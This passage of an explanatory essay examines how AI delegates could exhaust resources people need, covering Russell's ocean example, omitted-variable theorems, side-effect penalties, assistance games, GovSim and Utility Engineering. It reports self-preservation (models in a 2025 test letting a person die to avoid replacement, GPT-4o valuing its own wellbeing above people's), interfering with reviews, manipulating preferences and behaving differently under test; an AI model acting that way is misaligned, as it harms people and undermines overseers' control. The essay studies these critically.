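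A country that stopped at the human limit while its rival kept growing might still lose far more than a year's output. Shulman points out that machines which double every month grow 4,096-fold in a year, so a country with a one-year lead could claim resources across the solar system before anyone else arrived. The lead might become permanent, because the asteroids would already be taken.

Shulman thinks the great powers could agree to slow down if they dealt with this fear. He also suggests treating heat as a global problem like carbon emissions, with a quota for each country. If quotas were proportional to population, people whose labour had lost its value would still own something that machines needed. The quotas would limit only heat, so countries would need separate rules for farmland and pollution.

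### What moving industry off the planet would require

Computing is the easiest industry to move off Earth, because its product is information. Shulman suggests that computers in orbit could design drugs, for example, and send back the results. Space also has more sunlight. A panel there that always faces the Sun receives 1,360 watts per square metre, nearly seven times the average at a sunny site on the ground.

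Cooling is harder in space because there is no air or water to carry the heat away. A flat radiator at 57 °C can shed about 1,200 watts per square metre from its two sides, so a 1-gigawatt data centre would need about 0.8 square kilometres of radiators. It would also need about 3 square kilometres of solar panels, if they converted a quarter of the sunlight into electricity. At 3 kilograms per square metre, the radiators and panels together would weigh about 11,000 tonnes. Launching them at an assumed price of $1,000 per kilogram would cost about $11 billion, much less than the $50 billion or more that an AI data centre of this size costs on the ground. The $11 billion estimate leaves out the chips, their shielding from radiation, and repairs.

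To have an economy independent of the Earth, machines would have to mine the Moon or asteroids and make nearly everything there, including chips. A few data centres in orbit would not be enough. If the Earth had to supply every chip and panel, growth in space would still add factories, mines and waste heat on the ground. Lee's doubts about robots that can repair themselves and run a chip factory would apply even more strongly in space, where nobody could send a technician. If he is right, machines might reach the heat limit on Earth decades before they could leave, although the same difficulties would probably slow their growth on Earth too.

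Some industry, such as housing, hospitals and most food production, would have to stay near the people it served. Space power plants could supply it by beaming energy down, but they would add to the planet's waste heat, as nuclear power does, because they would bring in energy from sunlight that would otherwise have missed the Earth.

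## Whether habitability can be made part of what a delegate pursues

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines people asking a powerful AI system to make the oceans less acidic. The system finds a chemical reaction that works but uses up much of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and people suffocate. Nobody had thought to tell the system to preserve the oxygen.

Oxygen is an omitted variable in this example, something people care about but left out of the objective they gave the system. A slower reaction might have saved both the oceans and the air with few drawbacks. The system had no reason to look for one because its objective ranked methods only by their effect on acidity.

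Inverse reports a related example that Russell gave on BBC radio, in which people ask a climate-control system to return carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels. If the system has no other goal, getting rid of the people who emit carbon dioxide would help achieve it. In the ocean example people die as a by-product, while here their deaths serve the goal, but neither objective includes their survival.

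A longer list of goals would help, but such lists tend to be incomplete. Quanta Magazine (2020) gives an example from self-driving cars. The roboticist Dorsa Sadigh has often been stuck in San Francisco behind one that had stopped for something like a plastic bag blowing in the wind, because its programmers had told it to avoid moving objects.

### What the omitted-variable result proves

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when an incomplete objective does serious harm. It describes the world by L attributes that people value, and welfare, U, rises with each of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so they cannot all increase indefinitely, and each has a lower bound. People give the system a substitute objective that rises with only J of the attributes, where J is less than L. The system then keeps changing the world until it gets as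 close as possible to the best score on that objective.

If the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the system's objective ends up at its lower bound. The proof is that if an omitted attribute were above that bound, the system could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute included in its objective.

This first result leaves open whether the final state is bad, since the lower bounds might be tolerable. A second theorem gives two conditions under which welfare eventually falls below any chosen level, whichever attributes people listed and however the system searches. One condition is, roughly, that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The other is that an omitted attribute can fall low enough. Such cases typically involve diminishing returns, where each further gain in a listed attribute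 is worth less to people, while the omitted attributes become scarcer and more valuable.

A toy case with two attributes shows how this happens. Suppose output and oxygen share a budget of 100 units, and welfare is ln(output) + ln(oxygen), where ln is the natural logarithm. An extra unit of either is worth more when there is less of it.

| Output | Oxygen | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 6.80 |
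| 50 | 50 | 7.82 |
| 80 | 20 | 7.38 |
| 90 | 10 | 6.80 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

A delegate that starts in the first row and maximises output alone moves down the table. Its first 40 units of growth make people better off, and at 80 units of output they are still better off than at the start. Someone judging the delegate by its record so far might well give it more authority. Beyond 90 units of output, people are worse off than at the start, and as oxygen approaches zero, welfare falls without limit. The last step in the table raises output by only 1 percent but lowers welfare by 4.6, more than the whole move from an even split to 99 units.

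The endless fall comes from the logarithm in the toy case. Real people would die while some oxygen remained, and things could not then get any worse for them. The toy case also assumes that every unit of output uses up oxygen, but a solar farm on bare rock uses none. The theorem applies only where the things people value compete with each other, and only to a system that keeps optimizing.

Stopping early would therefore avoid the harm, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several works on limiting how hard a system optimises. In the toy case, the best stopping point is 50 units of output. But nobody could find that point without tracking oxygen, and people who knew to track it could have included it in the objective.

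### Where a machine's own need stops the decline

Now suppose the delegate's hardware fails when oxygen drops below M units. The delegate then has an instrumental reason to stop at 100 − M units of output. If M is 1, it stops at 99, where welfare is 4.60. If people suffocate below 20 units of oxygen, they die when output passes 80, and the delegate produces another 19 units before it stops.

Gas turbines need oxygen, so M might be 30 for a delegate that relied on them. The delegate would then stop at 70 units of output, where welfare is 7.65 and people can still breathe. Switching to solar panels would reduce M to zero, and the decline would resume.

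### Fixed limits

People could forbid the delegate from letting certain conditions fall below a set level, whatever its objective. In the toy case, requiring at least 50 units of oxygen produces the best possible result. A fixed limit doesn't require the delegate to care about anyone, and an outside inspector can check whether the delegate has kept to it.

This approach requires people to list the right conditions, which brings back the original problem. Add clean water to the toy case, so that output, oxygen and water share the 100 units and welfare is the sum of their three logarithms. An even split gives a welfare of 10.52. If people set a minimum of 33 units for oxygen but forget water, the delegate moves units from water to output. When only a tenth of a unit of water is left, welfare has fallen to 5.40.

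Even when a condition is on the list, a delegate that gains from using it up will go right to the limit, so the limit has to be safe for the most vulnerable people. A heat limit that suited healthy young adults would kill some older people. Many delegates can each stay within their own limits but together exceed what people can survive, unless someone sets a total limit and divides it among them. Some damage, such as warming, is delayed, so the limit has to apply to its cause.

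### Penalties for side effects

People could penalize the delegate for any change it wasn't asked to make, instead of listing everything worth protecting. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse the simplest version, in which a system keeps every unlisted attribute unchanged. If people also score the listed attributes correctly, every gain in the objective is a gain in welfare.

The guarantee can leave a delegate able to do very little. In the toy case with 10 units of output and 90 of oxygen, the budget is fully used, so a delegate that may not reduce the oxygen cannot increase output. If the world started with 10 units of output, 60 of oxygen and 30 unused, the delegate could raise output to 40 and welfare from 6.40 to 7.78.

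A softer penalty would allow some change, but people would have to decide how large to make the penalty. Starting again from 10 and 90, suppose the delegate scores one point for each unit of output and loses a fixed number of points for each unit of oxygen it uses. It takes all the oxygen if the penalty is less than one point per unit, and none if the penalty is more. A penalty that grows with the square of the oxygen used can make it stop in between. If using x units loses it 0.0125x² points, the delegate takes 40 units and stops at the even split. But whoever chose 0.0125 had to know in advance that 40 was the right amount.

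In real environments, the delegate also needs a definition of change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite a proposal by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein to compare the expected state of the world with what it would have been if the AI system had never existed. A delegate judged this way would have no reason to stop an epidemic it hadn't caused, and stopping one might count against it. The measure would also have to treat a lost orchard as more serious than a moved heap of gravel, which requires some knowledge of what people value. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues have compared several versions of the idea in gridworlds, small artificial environments laid out as squares. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect a robust version to remain difficult, because the set of things to leave alone is presumably large and partly unknown.

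### Updating the objective

People could instead watch what the delegate does and correct its objective as they go. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's version, people see the state of the world at regular intervals and then decide whether to keep the objective, change it or switch the system off.

Regular reviews are not enough against the worst possible system, which might destroy a great deal of something unlisted for a tiny gain before the first review. The only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get a better result by assuming that the system is "efficient", meaning that it gives up an unlisted attribute only when doing so lets it gain a listed one. People can then list the attributes they currently most want more of, let the system work for a while, and revise the list. As long as the system changes the world slowly compared with the time between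 reviews, each round makes people better off, until a small increase in any of the leading attributes would be worth the same to them.

In the toy case, output is the right thing to list at first, because people have only 10 units of it. If the delegate adds 10 units between reviews, people see an even split at the fourth review and can stop the delegate then. If it adds 89 units before the first review, they never get a second review.

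The method has other difficulties besides speed. People in the model see every attribute at each review, but a real town may not find out about a carcinogen in its water for twenty years. The people most affected may also have no part in the review. Reviews slow a company down too, which is why the boards in Critch's production web story gave up their meetings. The method also fails if the delegate can interfere with the reviews, because the guarantee depends on people remaining able to change the objective.

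Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that combining frequent updating with avoiding side effects would eventually reach the best possible state, but this requires the assumptions of both methods.

### Learning what people value

In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) argues that engineers should stop giving machines fixed objectives. He proposes machines that try to satisfy human preferences but start out uncertain what those preferences are. He models this mathematically as an "assistance game", in which a person knows the goal and a robot does not. The robot assigns probabilities to the possible goals and revises them as it observes what the person says and does.

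In the ocean example, a machine that didn't know whether people cared about oxygen would have a reason to ask, or to choose a reaction that left the atmosphere unchanged. Russell reports that such machines generally avoid changing things whose value they don't know. They also have no incentive to stop people from switching them off, because a person's decision to switch a machine off is evidence that it is doing something wrong.

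These results hold only under certain assumptions about the machine's starting probabilities. If none of the goals it considers possible involves oxygen, it cannot learn from observation that oxygen matters. A machine can also become confident too early. Once it believes it has learned everything that people could teach it, it has little reason to defer to them, even if it has misunderstood them.

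Human behaviour is also poor evidence about some of the things people need to live. Almost nobody has ever paid for ordinary air, so a machine that learned from purchases might conclude that air is worth nothing. It would have to infer from medicine, or from the panic of someone who cannot breathe, that people need air even though it is free.

Russell lists other unsolved problems. People make mistakes, and a machine that assumed they don't might infer that the loser of a chess game wanted to lose. People also disagree, so the machine needs some way to combine their interests. Finally, people's preferences change, and a machine could deliberately change them to make them easier to satisfy. For example, a delegate might raise a generation in comfortable sealed buildings until few of them missed the open air, and then claim to have satisfied their preferences.

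Training a language model on large amounts of human writing and judgements is a less formal way to teach it broad values. This training can cover far more than any list, including things that no designer thought of. It requires examples that lead the model to value people's survival in new situations, and a way to check that they have. Good answers to familiar questions are weak evidence of how the model will act when a decision about land or air is unlike anything in its training.

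### Knowing and weighing

Current language models can explain why people need oxygen. This seems to make Russell's ocean example outdated, since a system that understood chemistry well enough to change the oceans would surely know what suffocation is. Before such models existed, the roboticist Rodney Brooks similarly argued that no program could be smart enough to find ways to subvert human society without understanding the problems it was causing.

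Russell replies in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that the machine may well understand the problems, but it will not treat them as problems if its objective omits them. In the toy case, a delegate could predict exactly when people would die and still prefer 99 units of output to 50, because only output affects its score.

A person can ask a language model to restore the oceans in ordinary language instead of a formula, and the model can use what it knows about people to interpret the request. A model trained on human writing will probably understand, as most readers would, that the request doesn't include killing everyone. A simple misunderstanding like the one in Russell's example therefore seems less likely than it did in 2019. It is still uncertain how much weight the model gives to this understanding when it conflicts with a target, a deadline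 or a reward.

It also matters how much weight the delegate gives to habitability. Suppose it maximises ln(output) + w × ln(oxygen), where people would set w at 1. The plan that does this best leaves 100w/(1 + w) units of oxygen. With w at 1, this is 50. With w at 0.01, it is about 1 unit, almost the same as the 99 to 1 split in the table. Such a delegate counts people's need for oxygen in every decision but still takes nearly all of it. A small weight can be enough when protecting people takes almost no resources, as Christiano expects of a civilisation with other stars to use, but it gives people little protection on a planet where they and machines compete for the same resources.

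### How language models manage a shared resource

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models use up a resource they will need later. In their simulation, GovSim, five agents running the same model share a resource for twelve simulated months. In one version, they fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches in private, find out what the others took, and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's capacity, so the five agents can take 10 tons each every month indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers. The other two versions apply the same arithmetic to sheep on a pasture and to factories that pollute a river.

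Each model played each version five times, for 15 runs per model. GPT-4o did best, keeping the resource going for the full twelve months in 8 of its runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 7, GPT-4-turbo in 6, the open-weight model Qwen-110B in 3, and GPT-4 in 1. Most of the other models never did, and several destroyed the resource in the first month of every run. With so few runs, the order of the top three could easily be due to chance, but the gap between them and the weakest models is clear.

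These results are now mainly of historical interest, because all the models date from 2024 or earlier, but the reasons for the failures are more useful. Piatti and colleagues attribute most of them to the agents' inability to work out how their own catches would affect the group later. Survival improved significantly when the prompt asked the agents to consider what would happen if everyone did the same. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), which re-examines the GovSim experiments, the prompt stated that if everyone takes more than the sustainable amount, the shared resource will shrink next month. Many of the agents had apparently not worked this out, which is a failure of knowledge that better models may not repeat.

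Another test came closer to making agents weigh competing aims. The researchers let four GPT-4o agents settle into a routine for three months, then added a fifth that was told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. Successful runs fell from 8 to 5 out of 15. In one of the better runs, the newcomer took a lot at first, then cut back after the others talked to it.

Later work has given the agents more ways to govern themselves. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) examines whether agents in a GovSim commons can change their own rules, and even sacrifice themselves, when the resource is failing. It also cites experiments from 2025 and 2026 on elected leaders, reputation and penalties for overuse. People have used all of these to protect fisheries and pastures, so it makes sense to test whether they work for AI agents.

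GovSim is seriously limited as evidence about asymmetric vulnerability because every agent loses its own income if the lake dies. Even a selfish agent therefore has a reason to save the lake, and saving it for that reason does not show that the agent would do so for somebody else's benefit.

### How models weigh people against AI systems

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of short statements about the world and asked which implied state they would prefer, allowing only the answer "A" or "B". They repeated each question with the options reversed, then gave each outcome a score, choosing the scores that best explained the models' answers.

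To compare people with AI systems, the researchers varied the amount of each benefit. The model might have to choose between different numbers of years of healthy life for two people. For each beneficiary, the researchers fitted the curve U(N) = a ln(N) + b, where N is the amount, and calculated how much of one benefit the model treated as equal to a given amount of another. By this measure, GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI systems above that of some people. It also treated one life in Japan as worth about ten in the United States, although it may deny any such preference when asked directly.

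The largest models' choices were mostly consistent. Fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples of outcomes contained a circle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, these models named their own highest-scoring option more than 60 percent of the time. This suggests that the scores capture something about how the models choose, though they fail to predict many choices.

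The exchange rates are less reliable than the general pattern, because the logarithm can turn a slight preference into a large ratio. Suppose two beneficiaries have the same a, but their values of b differ by 0.23. If a is 1, one unit for the favoured beneficiary is worth about 1.26 for the other. If a is 0.1, because the amounts have little effect on the model's choices, the same difference gives a ratio of about 10. A model whose choices depended mostly on the names could therefore appear to value some lives ten times as much as others.

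The forced choice is a further weakness because it gives a model no way to rate two lives as equally valuable. The researchers also average over both orders of the options, so a model that always answers "A" looks the same as one that is indifferent. It is also unclear what "your wellbeing" means for a language model. None of the questions about exchange rates asked a model to act or gave it anything to gain or lose by its answer.

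Mazeika and colleagues also trained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizen assembly built from US census profiles. This reduced the model's political bias, including in situations the training had not covered, which is some evidence that people can adjust how much weight a model gives to different outcomes. However, the assembly was artificial, and the test was about politics rather than air or water, and a model has many political examples to learn from.

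In June 2025 Anthropic tested, in a deliberately artificial scenario, whether models would let a person die to avoid being replaced, and some did. Russell concludes from evidence of this kind that AI systems "consider their own existence to be more important than that of human beings", as quoted in PC Gamer. Such tests can't support so broad a conclusion, because a model that makes a terrible choice in one invented situation may choose differently when the wording or instructions change.

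Simulated choices cannot show how often a model would choose the same way with real equipment, where it might have more time, better information and people checking its work. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual, or treat the scenario as fiction and behave worse. The studies also cover short periods. GovSim lasts twelve simulated months, and when Mazeika and colleagues studied how models value the future, they asked about sums of money at most five years away. A delegate that leased farmland for solar panels would have to keep protecting the town's food and water for 25 years, through changes in prices, rivals and its own software.
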